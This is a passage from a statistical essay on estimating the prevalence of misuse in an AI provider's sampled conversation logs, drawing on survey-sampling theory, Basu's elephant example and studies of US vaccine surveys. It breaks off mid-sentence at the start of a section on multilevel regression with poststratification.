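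To draw the sample, the software picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, computes −log(U)/w, and keeps the m posts with the smallest results. The largest result that it keeps is the threshold, τ. A post with weight w falls below a given threshold with probability

π ≈ 1 − exp(−wτ)

The formula is approximate because τ varies from draw to draw. Pinterest stores τ with each day's run, so anyone with access to the records can later recover the inclusion probabilities from τ and the posts' weights. A provider could produce a log close to the invented one by giving flagged conversations a weight of 56 and unflagged ones a weight of 1. With τ at 0.0051, the formula gives inclusion probabilities of 25% for flagged conversations and 0.51% for unflagged ones.

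For prevalence, the paper sets out a Hansen–Hurwitz ratio, with Y equal to 1 for a violating post and p its chance of selection on one draw:

θ̂ = Σ(CY/p) / Σ(C/p)

With the production settings, the view count C cancels out of C/p, so each sampled post is weighted in inverse proportion to the sum of its risk score and the floor. For samples drawn without replacement, the paper recommends a Hájek-type ratio estimator that uses the inclusion probabilities π recovered from τ.

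Pinterest's dashboards also report Kish's effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

(Σa)²/Σa²

where a is each record's weight in the estimate, here C/p. If the weights are all equal, this is the actual sample size, and it falls as they become more uneven. For the invented log it is about 5,200 out of 10,000. Taken literally, that would make the log less informative than a uniform sample of 10,000, but a uniform sample would need about 15,000 conversations to match its standard error. Kish's formula considers only how uneven the weights are and gives no credit for sampling heavily where misuse is common.

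The paper's simulations show the same limitation. Dobi and colleagues created a population of 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% broke the rule, and drew samples of 10,000. When they made the risk score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% because the samples contained fewer violations, even though the effective sample size rose slightly, from 43% to 49% of the actual one. Bias stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

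Relying too heavily on the score did more damage. Raising b from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At b = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at b = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

These simulations can test for bias because their true prevalence is known. The production evidence is more limited, but it shows that using risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas, with the same number of labels.

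### The case for random selection since 1934

A 1926 report for the International Statistical Institute accepted both random selection and purposive selection, in which a statistician picks groups that together resemble the population. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, challenged purposive selection using the work of two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani. They had to choose part of the 1921 Italian census to keep before the original sheets were destroyed, and they picked 29 of the country's 214 districts. According to Kalton, the selection matched the country on the averages of seven characteristics but often failed to match it on others. Similarly, if a provider assembled a log to match its traffic by language and product, the log could still misrepresent how often misuse occurs.

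Neyman proposed the confidence interval, which requires no prior probabilities for what the population might look like. With large enough random samples, the intervals miss the true value no more often than the stated rate, "whatever the unknown properties of the population", as Rao and Fuller quote him. The five unflagged cases in the invented log show why the sample has to be large. Arthur Bowley was not persuaded about confidence intervals when Neyman presented the paper. *The Second Controversy*, a history of the dispute, suggests that others accepted them largely because Neyman was certainly right that 29 districts were too few and the modelling inadequate.

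The main attraction of the approach since then has been that a mistaken belief about the population makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the classifier in the invented example had flagged its 20,000 conversations at random, the weighted estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would rise from 443 to about 754.

According to Kalton, this guarantee requires not only known and positive selection probabilities but also a complete frame, a response from every sampled unit, and the use of weights in the analysis. Users may delete some sampled conversations before anyone labels them, which has the same effect as non-response. The guarantee also requires correct labels.

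Even when all these conditions hold, the analyst still has to choose an estimator. Godambe proved in 1955 that, within a broad class of linear unbiased estimators, none has the smallest variance for every population. Aronow and Lopatto instead look for the unbiased estimator with the smallest worst-case error when each value has known limits. For labels of 0 or 1 and independent selection, that estimator subtracts ½ from each label before weighting and adds N/2 at the end. In the invented population, with independent selection, this would halve the worst-case standard error, from about 13,800 cases to 6,900. But Horvitz–Thompson reaches its worst case only if every conversation is misuse. At the true prevalence, its standard error is 444, while the other estimator's is still 6,900. An analyst who is confident that misuse is rare should therefore prefer Horvitz–Thompson, but that confidence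 comes from knowledge of the population, not from the sampling rule.

### Basu's elephants

In Basu's (1971) circus example, an owner needs the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years ago, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't random, so they agree to select Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900. They draw Sambo, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If they had drawn the big elephant Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

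The weights are correct, and the estimator is unbiased. If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes and the herd weighs 200, Sambo contributes 0.99 × 4.04 = 4 tonnes to the average estimate over all possible samples. Each other elephant contributes its own weight, which brings the average to 200. But no possible sample gives an estimate near 200, because the plan gives about 4 tonnes 99% of the time and thousands of tonnes otherwise.

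DasGupta (2011), in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu*, reprints part of the discussion that followed. Koop and Godambe blamed the sampling plan, because its probabilities were unrelated to what the owner knew about the elephants. Koop would have made them proportional to the old weights. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate then equals the herd's old total weight multiplied by the ratio of the selected elephant's current weight to its old weight, which is sensible whichever elephant is selected. Basu replied that this ratio estimate is good however the owner selects the elephant, and that the unequal probabilities serve only to let Koop call it unbiased.

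Hájek kept the probabilities and changed the estimator. He proposed multiplying the known total of the old weights by Σ(y/π)/Σ(A/π), where A is an elephant's old weight. For a sample of one elephant, π cancels, leaving the same growth ratio, y/A. Without the old weights, the Hájek estimate is 50 times the selected elephant's weight, which is the calculation the owner originally wanted to use. Basu saw no particular merit in Hájek's version over the plain ratio.

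These replies fix the elephant estimate, but usage logs can still have the same problem. The invented log is fairly safe because no record has a weight above 196. But if a provider sampled by a continuous risk score, a misuse conversation with a score near zero might have an inclusion probability of 1 in 100,000. If it did enter the log, it would add 100,000 cases to the estimate and push the estimated prevalence above 10%. Switching to the Hájek estimator would help little, because that one record would still have a weight of 100,000 in a denominator of about a million. Setting a higher minimum probability before the draw would protect the estimate better.

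Basu also objected that a surveyor can choose only one set of probabilities but usually has many totals to estimate. This is a serious problem for logs sampled with a risk classifier. Suppose the 980 unflagged cases are all of one kind that the classifier never detects. In the invented log, the estimate of their number has a standard error of 437, compared with about 311 for a uniform sample of 10,000. Pinterest reduces the problem by choosing the risk scores and sampling settings separately for each policy.

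Dropping the weights altogether would be worse. Datta and Polson show that a Bayesian estimator that ignores the inclusion probabilities is biased when those probabilities are correlated with the outcome, as they are in any log that favours suspicious conversations. The estimator in effect adds one imaginary positive record and one negative, then takes the raw share, which gives 506/10,002, or 5.06%, for the invented log. It was the most accurate method in their simulations where selection was unrelated to the outcome.

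Basu's advice to disregard the sampling plan applied only when the plan depended solely on things the surveyor already knew, such as the elephants' old weights. If the owner instead asked the trainer for the first three elephants that came to mind, Basu thought the data would be impossible to analyse, since the trainer might have thought of those elephants because they had stopped eating. He thought an owner who had to rely on the trainer should ask for a random selection, because a known selection method is easier to trust than an unknown one, even if the unknown one might be better.

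## What can a log show when its inclusion probabilities are unknown?

An analyst who doesn't know the individual inclusion probabilities can still convert the raw share of misuse in a log into a prevalence if they know the selection ratio, ρ. This ratio is the average inclusion probability of misuse records divided by that of all other records.

Suppose a population contains M misuse records and N − M others, with average inclusion probabilities π₁ and π₀. The log will contain about π₁M misuse records and π₀(N − M) others. The odds of misuse, meaning the number of misuse records for each other record, are therefore

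odds in the log = π₁M / π₀(N − M) = ρ × odds in the population

Dividing the odds in the log by ρ gives the population odds. For anything rare, the odds are almost the same as the prevalence.

The invented log contains 505 of the month's 2,980 misuse conversations, or 16.9%, and 9,495 of the 997,020 others, or 0.95%. The ratio of these two rates, ρ, is about 17.8. The odds of misuse in the log are 505/9,495, or 0.0532. Dividing by 17.8 gives odds of 0.00299 for the whole month, which is a prevalence of 0.298%.

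But this calculation of ρ used the figure of 2,980, which the analyst is trying to find. The records determine only the odds in the log. If ρ were 1, the same records would imply a prevalence of 5.05%, as in the earlier example where the provider drew 1% of both flagged and unflagged conversations. If ρ were 100, they would imply 0.05%, and if it were 0.1, they would imply 35%. Collecting more records at the same rates would give a more precise estimate of the raw share but would not reduce the uncertainty about ρ.

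### What the records rule out by themselves

*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Kline and Masten, 2025) defines the identified set of a quantity as all the values consistent with the observed data and the analyst's assumptions. The log contains 505 misuse records and 9,495 others. If the analyst otherwise knows only that the month had a million conversations, any number of the remaining 990,000 could be misuse, so prevalence is between 0.05% and 99.05%.

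By this definition, a uniform sample of 10,000 would leave a range just as wide, because random selection makes a large difference between the sampled and unsampled records improbable but doesn't rule it out. In a uniform sample with a raw share of 5.05%, the sampled and unsampled shares would differ by less than about 0.43 percentage points in 95% of draws. In the invented log, they differ by 4.8 points, since only 0.25% of the unsampled conversations are misuse. An analyst who doesn't know the sampling rule can't calculate how likely a given difference is and has to assume a limit on it instead.

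### How much the raw share is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a raw share is always the product of three terms:

raw share − prevalence = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the log, θ is the prevalence of misuse, and σ is the standard deviation of the labels, which is √(θ(1 − θ)) for yes/no data. The term r, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being misuse and being in the log. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any log with correct labels, however the log was compiled.

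For the invented log, r is about 0.0876, √((1 − f)/f) is 9.95 and σ is 0.0545. Their product is 0.0475, the 4.75-point error. Meng also derives an effective sample size, the size of the uniform random sample that would have the same mean squared error:

n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f)r²)

This gives 1.3, so the raw share from the 10,000 labelled records has the same mean squared error as the share from a random sample of between one and two conversations. With the correct weights, the estimate from the same log is as accurate as one from a random sample of about 15,000.

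Even a tiny correlation can make an estimate for a large population far less accurate than its sample size suggests. From survey data on the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated r at about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, an estimate of Trump's support based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400. For a given r, the error measured in standard errors of a uniform sample grows with the square root of the population. In the invented month it is about 88 standard errors, and it would be about 880 if traffic were a hundred times larger. As the amount of data grows, the usual confidence interval gets narrower around the wrong value.

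The effective sample size is easy to misread when misuse is rare. A single random conversation would almost always be innocent, giving an estimate of 0%, which is much closer to 0.298% than 5.05% is. The estimate has a large mean squared error only because about one time in 336 the conversation is misuse and the estimate is 100%. If the provider removed every case of misuse from the log, the raw share would be 0%, r would be only −0.0055, and the log's effective sample size would be about 335 random conversations. By this measure, a log with no misuse is far better than one with 505 cases, though it would be useless for studying misuse. Meng warns against judging r by its size alone, because its possible values are limited when an outcome or a sampling fraction is close to zero.

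The analyst can't estimate r from the log either, because the log has no unselected records to compare with the selected ones. Meng could calculate r after the election because the official results gave the true vote share.

### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

Official counts made a similar check possible during the Covid pandemic. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with the number of American adults who had received a first dose according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The largest survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, had about 250,000 respondents a week and by May 2021 overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 respondents in each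 wave, overestimated it by 14 points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 respondents, was off by 4.2 points in mid-May, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. A modest selection ratio can produce an error like this. If 60% of adults had received a first dose, and they were 2.2 times as likely as others to end up among the respondents, 77% of respondents would be vaccinated.

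The surveys' weights were already meant to correct for unequal participation. The Facebook survey's weights allowed for non-response and for adults who don't use Facebook, according to *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023). But they left out education, and adults without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. Leaving out education can't fully explain the error, because the Household Pulse weighted on both education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Sampling was apparently informative: vaccinated people were more likely to respond even after adjusting for the recorded characteristics. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship and living in a rural area as possible reasons, since neither of the large surveys weighted on them.

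In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied to criticism of the Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They accepted that it overestimated uptake but objected to judging the whole survey by its effective sample size, because they had designed it to detect sudden changes and compare places. In their simulation, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, and over 70,000 earlier in the year, to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. Both figures are below the survey's 250,000 responses but far above its effective sample size of 10, which is too few people to rank 50 states.

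They also pointed out that the calculation attributes all error to selection. If an interviewer were so intimidating that everyone claimed to be vaccinated, the data defect correlation would be large even in a random sample. The Axios–Ipsos question may have reduced such pressure, because it asked whether respondents knew anyone who had been vaccinated, so they could answer "yes" if a relative or acquaintance had been. Reinhart and Tibshirani offered this only as one possible explanation, since nobody had tested the different wordings on the same people.

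### Bounds from a limit on the probabilities

Without an official count, an analyst can still assume a limit on how unequal the inclusion probabilities were and calculate which prevalences remain possible. Aronow and Lee (2013) introduced this method in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities* and applied it to a sample of needles from a syringe tracking and testing programme in New Haven. They let each probability take any value in an assumed interval and found the lowest and highest values the Hájek estimator could take.

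The Hájek estimate depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so the assumption comes down to the probability limit, γ, an upper limit on the largest inclusion probability divided by the smallest. Each record's weight can then be anything from 1 to γ. For a yes/no outcome, the extremes are easy to find. Raising the weight of a misuse record always raises the estimate, and raising the weight of any other record always lowers it. The lowest estimate therefore gives every misuse record a weight of 1 and every other record a weight of γ, and the highest does the reverse. With m misuse records and k others, the bounds are

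m/(m + γk) and γm/(γm + k)

The odds identity gives the lower bound when ρ = γ and the upper bound when ρ = 1/γ. In the invented log, the true limit γ is 49, because flagged conversations had a 25% chance of selection and unflagged ones had a 0.51% chance. The lower bound is 505/(505 + 49 × 9,495), or 0.11%, and the upper bound is 24,745/(24,745 + 9,495), or 72%.

| Assumed γ | Lowest prevalence | Highest prevalence |
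|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.53% | 35% |
| 49 | 0.11% | 72% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 84% |

The first two rows exclude the true prevalence of 0.298%, which shows the risk of setting γ too low in order to get a more useful range. Sampling error matters much less, since allowing for it at γ = 49 would widen the range only to about 0.10% to 74%.

The top of the range comes from assuming that the provider was 49 times less likely to select misuse than other conversations, which is hard to believe for a log that favours suspicious conversations. If the analyst assumes instead that misuse was not under-sampled (ρ is at least 1), prevalence can't exceed the raw share of 5.05%, and the range becomes 0.11% to 5.05%. A provider's statement that it sampled flagged conversations more heavily would support this assumption if the classifier is more likely to flag misuse than other conversations.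 The assumption would be much weaker if the provider had already removed banned accounts from the log.

The remaining range spans a factor of nearly 50, but it can still contradict a specific claim. If the provider said that less than 0.1% of its traffic was misuse, ρ would have to be at least 53. The provider could then explain why misuse was at least 53 times as likely as other traffic to enter the log, or withdraw the claim.

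### Narrowing the range with published totals

*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) narrows these bounds by restricting the shape of the outcome's distribution, for example by assuming that it is symmetrical or that its density is log-concave, which rules out multiple peaks. This can work well for outcomes measured on a scale, such as test scores, because the extreme weights would often imply an implausibly lopsided population. It seldom helps with yes/no labels, because prevalence alone determines their distribution and leaves no separate shape to restrict. Assuming symmetry, for instance, would force prevalence to be 50%.

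A more promising approach for usage logs is to use facts about the whole population. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (Tudball, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) rules out any weights that contradict a known total. If the analyst knows the population average of a characteristic the log records, the weighted average in the log has to match it, apart from sampling error.

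Suppose each record in the invented log shows whether the provider's classifier flagged it, and the provider also publishes that the classifier flagged 2% of the month's conversations. The 5,000 unflagged records must then have 49 times as much total weight as the 5,000 flagged ones. If γ is 49, the only relative weights that satisfy this are 1 for every flagged record and 49 for every unflagged one, so the range shrinks to the true value of 0.298%. If γ is less than 49, no weights satisfy it, so the assumed limit must be too low.

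With a more cautious γ of 100, the published figure would narrow the range from 0.05%–84% to 0.10%–1.2%. The estimate reaches 1.2% only if misuse is treated as under-sampled among flagged conversations, with about 11 times the weight of the others there, and every unflagged record, misuse or not, gets the top weight of 100. Total traffic would be much less useful than the flag count. Knowing that the 10,000 records came from a million conversations fixes the average weight at 100 but doesn't determine how the weight is divided between misuse and everything else. At γ = 49, knowing the total wouldn't narrow the range at all.

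Tudball and colleagues applied their method to UK Biobank, a health study that only 5.5% of the people invited had joined. They estimated how staying in school until 16 affected the chance of earning more than £31,000 a year. The unweighted estimate was 0.18, or 18 percentage points. Using only limits on how strongly certain characteristics could influence participation, they got a range from −1.34 to 0.94, too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative. The weights that produced each end of that range implied that about 96% of British households had incomes above £31,000, when the true figure was 21%. After they also constrained the weights using the response rate, the proportion of men, the proportion of households above that income and the average age, the range narrowed to 0.08–0.22.

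Some of that precision comes from Tudball and colleagues making a stronger assumption than Aronow and Lee do. They used a logistic model in which a few recorded characteristics determine each person's probability of taking part. The results also depend on the assumed limits and the totals. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports an alternative version of the analysis that let some people be up to 100 times as likely as others to participate, used different constraints, and got 0.18–0.27. The estimated effect is positive in both versions, but much of the second range lies above the top of the first.

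### Records with no chance of selection

None of these methods covers traffic that could not enter the log at all, such as conversations under a zero-retention agreement. Their inclusion probability is zero, so no finite γ applies to them, and the analyst has to treat them as a separate population. If a fraction e of traffic is excluded, then

θ = (1 − e) × θ_in + e × θ_out

where θ_in is the prevalence in the traffic that could have been sampled and θ_out the prevalence in the rest. With no information about the excluded traffic, θ_out could be anything from 0% to 100%.

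Suppose a provider excludes 40% of its traffic from sampling and that prevalence in the other 60% is 0.298%. The sampled part contributes 0.18% to the total. The excluded part could contribute between 0 and 40 percentage points, so total prevalence is between 0.18% and 40.2%. Each additional percentage point of traffic excluded adds almost one percentage point to the upper bound. To keep that bound below 1% without further assumptions, the provider would have to exclude less than about 0.7% of its traffic.

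The upper bound assumes that every excluded conversation is misuse, which is implausible for ordinary business customers. The analyst can instead make an explicit assumption about how far the misuse rates of included and excluded conversations might differ. If neither rate is more than ten times the other, θ_out is between 0.03% and 2.98%, and total prevalence is between 0.19% and 1.37%. Kline and Masten limit the difference between two averages instead of their ratio. If the two rates differ by no more than one percentage point, total prevalence is between 0.18% and 0.70%. A ratio is usually easier to judge for rare events, because a one-point difference sounds small but here allows the excluded rate to be more than four times the included rate.

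If the 0.298% is an estimate from a weighted sample, the range also needs a margin for sampling error. *Confidence intervals for partially identified parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) distinguishes an interval that should cover the whole range of possible values from one that should cover only the true value. The second can be slightly narrower because, when the range is wide, the interval can in practice miss a true value near one end only on that side. With the invented log's standard error of 0.044 percentage points, the lower limit would be about 0.13% for the whole range and 0.14% for the true value. Both adjustments are much smaller than the 40 percentage points that come from the exclusion.

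The Household Pulse excluded some households in this way. The Census Bureau drew households at random, but only from the roughly 81% for which it had a mobile number or an email address. Even if every sampled household had responded, the estimate would have had a range 19 points wide without assumptions about the other 19%. Ipsos instead recruited by post and gave internet access to panel members who lacked it. When Bradley and colleagues removed this offline group's 21 respondents from one wave, the estimated vaccination rate rose by half a point, further from the CDC figure.

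### Measuring a change without knowing the level

A log can sometimes show how much misuse has changed even though it can't show how common misuse is. If ρ is the same in two months, it cancels when the analyst divides one month's odds by the other's:

population odds in month 2 / population odds in month 1 = log odds ratio of the records

where "log odds ratio of the records" means the odds in the second log divided by the odds in the first.

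 No logarithm is involved.

Suppose the raw share of misuse rises from 5.05% to 8.0% the following month. The odds rise from 0.0532 to 0.0870, a factor of 1.64. If ρ hasn't changed, the population odds have also risen by a factor of 1.64, whatever ρ is. With 10,000 records in each month, the factor has a sampling-error range of about 1.46 to 1.83. If the analyst knew that ρ was 17.8 in both months, they could also report that prevalence rose from 0.298% to 0.49%. Without ρ, they can report the proportional increase but not the increase in percentage points.

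Epidemiologists rely on the same cancellation in case-control studies. To study smoking and lung cancer, they might recruit 500 patients with the disease and 500 people without it. The study can't show how common lung cancer is, because the researchers set the proportion of patients themselves. It can still show how much higher the odds of lung cancer are among smokers, provided that the researchers over-sampled patients to the same degree among smokers and non-smokers. If they recruited the people without lung cancer at a clinic where smokers were unusually common, the comparison would be wrong. In a usage log, the month takes the place of smoking, so the selection ratio has to be the same in both months.

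If ρ had risen from 17.8 to 27, the same raw share of 8.0% would mean a prevalence of only 0.32%. Retuning the classifier could raise ρ this much. Suppose it now raises fewer false alarms, flagging about 14,100 conversations instead of 20,000, and catches 70% of misuse instead of 67%. The provider still labels 5,000 flagged conversations, but more of them are misuse, so the raw share jumps even though misuse has risen by only 8%. If misuse had not risen at all, ρ would have to have risen by a factor of 1.64 to produce the same raw share. An analyst can report that factor and let readers judge whether so large a change is plausible.

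ρ can change even when the sampling rule stays fixed, because the kind of misuse can change. Suppose the classifier and the sampling rates stay the same, but misuse that the classifier misses grows from 980 cases to 3,000. Prevalence rises from 0.298% to 0.50%, but only about ten more of these cases reach the log, so the raw share barely changes.

| | Prevalence | ρ | Raw share |
|---|---|---|---|
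| First month | 0.298% | 17.8 | 5.05% |
| All misuse grows in proportion | 0.49% | 17.8 | 8.0% |
| Classifier retuned | 0.32% | 27 | 8.0% |
| Only undetected misuse grows | 0.50% | 10.8 | 5.15% |

In a dispute over the vaccine surveys, Reinhart and Tibshirani argued that a biased survey can track trends if its bias is constant or changes slowly. Bradley and colleagues answered that both large surveys had overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, as well as its level.

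A model in Reinhart and Tibshirani's reply shows how both can be right. Half of the population has a 2% probability of answering the survey. The other half is more sceptical of vaccines and has a 0.5% probability of answering. The sceptical half is always half as likely to be vaccinated, so if v is the vaccination rate in the first half, the true overall rate is 0.75v. The first half supplies 80% of the respondents, so the survey's estimate is 0.9v. The error is 0.15v, which grows from zero to 15 percentage points as v rises from 0 to 100%, even though nobody's probability of answering changes. Because the estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate, the survey measures proportional growth correctly but overstates growth in percentage points by a fifth.

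In the actual data, Reinhart and Tibshirani found a roughly straight-line relationship between the survey and the CDC figures in each state for the first few months, as the model predicts, but the lines flattened in April and May. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that hesitant people may have become more willing both to get vaccinated and to respond to the survey, or that the CDC's figures had begun to include children aged 12 and over, whom the survey didn't cover. The slope also differed between states, so comparisons between states were less reliable than comparisons within a state over time. A usage log could have the same weakness if the classifier works better in some languages than in others, because ρ would then differ between languages even in a single month.

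If the records show which ones were flagged, an analyst can check for some of these changes by tracking flagged and unflagged records separately. In the last row of the table, misuse among the 5,000 unflagged records triples from 5 cases to about 15, while the flagged records show no change. The raw share of misuse in the whole log barely changes because the 500 flagged cases far outnumber the unflagged ones.

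## What does model-based inference put in place of the probabilities?

Model-based inference replaces the inclusion probabilities with an assumption that the conversations outside the log resemble those inside it in some stated way. The analyst counts the misuse in the log, predicts how much there is in the rest of the traffic, and adds the two:

estimated total = misuse observed in the log + misuse predicted among the unsampled records

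In 1970, Richard Royall proposed basing survey inference on such predictions. Most survey statisticians had by then accepted Neyman's case for random selection, and Brewer's *The Third Controversy* compares reading Royall's paper to seeing Neyman's stood on its head. Royall's *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory* explains the idea with a sample of 32 American hospitals. They discharged 3.1 patients per bed overall in a month, so a hospital outside the sample with 400 beds probably discharged about 1,240. This assumes that the ratio is the same at the other hospitals. Royall wouldn't assume that if they were in France, even if a random draw had just happened to leave the French hospitals out.

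For the invented log, the simplest model gives every conversation the same probability of misuse. The analyst applies the raw share of 5.05% to the 990,000 unsampled conversations and gets a total of 50,500 cases instead of 2,980. A better model has one rate for flagged conversations and another for unflagged ones. With this model, the analyst would expect 1,500 cases among the 15,000 unsampled conversations that are flagged (10%) and 975 among the 975,000 that are unflagged (0.1%). Adding the 505 cases in the log gives the correct total of 2,980.

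The analyst doesn't need the number of conversations to get the prevalence. It is enough to know that the classifier flagged 2% of the month's traffic:

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.298%

This method, called poststratification, sorts the sampled records into groups and weights each group's rate by the group's share of the population. The calculation uses neither the 25% nor the 0.51% inclusion probability, and its standard error is the same as for the weighted estimate, about 443 cases. But the estimate is sensitive to the published share. If the provider had rounded that share to the nearest whole percentage point, the true share could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, and the estimate could range from 0.25% to 0.35%.

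With a probability limit of 100, the same published share is compatible with misuse rates from 0.10% to 1.2%. Poststratification reduces that range to a single figure by assuming that, within each group, misuse was as likely to enter the log as anything else.

### When can an analyst ignore the sampling rule?

Statisticians call sampling ignorable when an assumption of this kind holds. Let s be the set of records in the log, y the labels of all records in the population, and z whatever the provider used to choose the sample, such as the flags. Sugden and Smith (1984), in *Ignorable and informative designs in survey sampling inference*, take their basic condition from Scott (1977):

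p(s | y, z) = p(s | z)

For a given z, the chance of drawing this particular log must not depend on the labels. A random draw within groups formed from z meets this condition because it doesn't use the labels.

Rubin (1976) had shown that Bayesian and likelihood methods can manage with less:

p(s | y, z) = p(s | yₛ, z)

Here yₛ stands for the labels of the sampled records. Selection may depend on labels the analyst can see, but not on the others. Suppose reviewers read unflagged conversations in random order, stop at the fifth case of misuse, and find it in the 5,000th conversation. A Bayesian analyst reaches the same conclusion as if the reviewers had planned to read 5,000. An analyst who wants an estimator that is unbiased over repeated draws has to allow for the stopping rule, and would use 4/4,999, or 0.08%, instead of 5/5,000, or 0.1%. Authors therefore define these terms differently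 depending on their purpose. *On the definition of an informative vs. an ignorable nuisance process* (Bonnéry and Sedransk, 2019) proposes a general definition that covers both kinds of inference, and estimation, prediction and testing.

Both conditions take z as known for the whole population. The provider knows it, but an outside analyst usually has only some of this information, d. Sugden and Smith show that the outsider can ignore the sampling rule if

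p(s | z) = p(s | d)

for every z that is consistent with d. In other words, whatever the outsider doesn't know about the traffic must make no difference to the chance of drawing this log. A rule that is ignorable for the provider may therefore be informative for everyone else. Applied to usage logs, their results for common sampling designs are as follows.

| How the provider sampled | What the analyst knows, besides the type of rule | Can the analyst ignore the rule? |
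|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | The sampled records | Yes |
| 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged, with a fixed score threshold for flagging | The flag on each sampled record | No |
| Same | Also the number of conversations flagged that month | Yes |
| 5,000 of each, with the classifier always flagging the top 2% of scores | The flag on each sampled record | Yes |
| In proportion to a risk score | Inclusion probabilities of the sampled records | No |
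| Same | Inclusion probabilities of all records | Yes, for the two selection schemes they examined |

With a fixed threshold, the number of flagged conversations changes from month to month, and the log doesn't show that number. If the classifier always flags the top 2%, the analyst can work out the number from the rule.

The fifth row differs from what weighting requires. An analyst can calculate a Hájek estimate from the inclusion probabilities of the sampled records alone. Those probabilities aren't enough to make the rule ignorable, because the chance of drawing this log also depends on the probabilities of the records left out of it.

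Sugden and Smith also show that an analyst can sometimes ignore the selection rule for one purpose but not another. In their example, a surveyor picks a single unit at random, by taking the largest, or with probability proportional to size. All three methods lead to the same conclusion about how the outcome depends on size, but to different predictions for the population total. Similarly, the invented log alone is enough to estimate the misuse rate among flagged conversations, but not the month's prevalence.

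All these results apply when the analyst knows what kind of rule the provider used. According to Sugden and Smith, an unknown mechanism requires further assumptions. To defend ignorability, the analyst must know which characteristics affected selection, have data on them for each record, know how common they are in the full traffic, and have grounds to believe that nothing else connected with misuse affected selection. A provider can supply the first three. The last is hard to establish for a log compiled without written rules.

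### An informative log that looks ordinary

Suppose the provider also adds conversations that users have reported, which makes unflagged misuse five times as likely to enter the log as other unflagged conversations. About 25 of the 980 unflagged cases get in instead of 5, so misuse makes up 0.5% of the 5,000 unflagged records. Poststratification now gives

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.69%

This is more than twice the true prevalence. The 95% interval, from about 0.50% to 0.88%, doesn't contain the truth.

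The analyst can't discover the mistake from the records, because the model has one rate for each group and so fits the log exactly. A month with 4,900 unflagged cases and no user reports would have produced the same log, and 0.69% would then have been correct. Royall favours models but warns that a failure that isn't apparent in the sample can seriously mislead.

Something similar happened to American statistics on natural gas. *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling* (Valliant, 2025) describes a monthly government survey of about 220 large companies, which produce 85% to 90% of the gas in the 48 contiguous states. The government uses their data to predict the output of the remaining companies. In 2008 the large companies raised production faster than the small ones, mostly by extracting shale gas. The predictions for small producers were therefore too high, and so were the totals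 for some states. Industry analysts claimed that the inflated figures had pushed down gas prices. The data from the sampled companies were correct, so checking them could not have revealed the error.

An extra log field showing whether each record came from the random draw or a user report would prevent the error in the invented example. The analyst could then set aside the 20 reported cases, leaving 5 cases among 4,980 unflagged records, and the estimate would return to 0.298%.

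Outsiders have particular reason to worry about such hidden steps. Chambers (2014), in *Survey Sampling In Official Statistics*, says that selection bias is rarely a concern unless someone else did the sampling or the records obtained differ from those selected. Outsiders who analyse a provider's log are in the first situation, and deletions can create the second.

Ignorability is harder to defend when people hide their misuse by trying to make their conversations resemble ordinary ones. The problem arises when selection depends partly on signs of misuse that the log doesn't record, such as a reviewer's suspicion. Of two conversations with identical recorded fields, one with conspicuous misuse is then more likely to be sampled than one with well-hidden misuse. Hiding doesn't make sampling informative when conversations are drawn at random from the unflagged ones, because hidden misuse is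 sampled at the same rate as everything else there, although reviewers may fail to recognise it.

This can make the estimate too low. Suppose the log contains 5 unflagged cases of misuse, as it originally did, but unflagged misuse was only a fifth as likely to enter the log as other unflagged conversations. The true prevalence would be about 0.69%, but poststratification would still give 0.298%.

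In an ordinary survey, an analyst can often make ignorability more plausible by adjusting for more characteristics, such as a hospital's number of beds, which hospitals don't change to stay out of the survey. Adjusting helps less here, because people who want to avoid detection may change their behaviour in response to whatever the provider monitors.

### Many groups and few cases

Even without concealment, two groups may not be enough. If the provider sampled some languages or products more heavily than others, and the rate of misuse differs between them, the analyst has to group the records by language and product as well as by flag. The groups soon become so small that many contain no misuse.

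Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, deals with small groups by letting them share information. The analyst first fits a regression for the misuse rate pⱼ in each group j, such as

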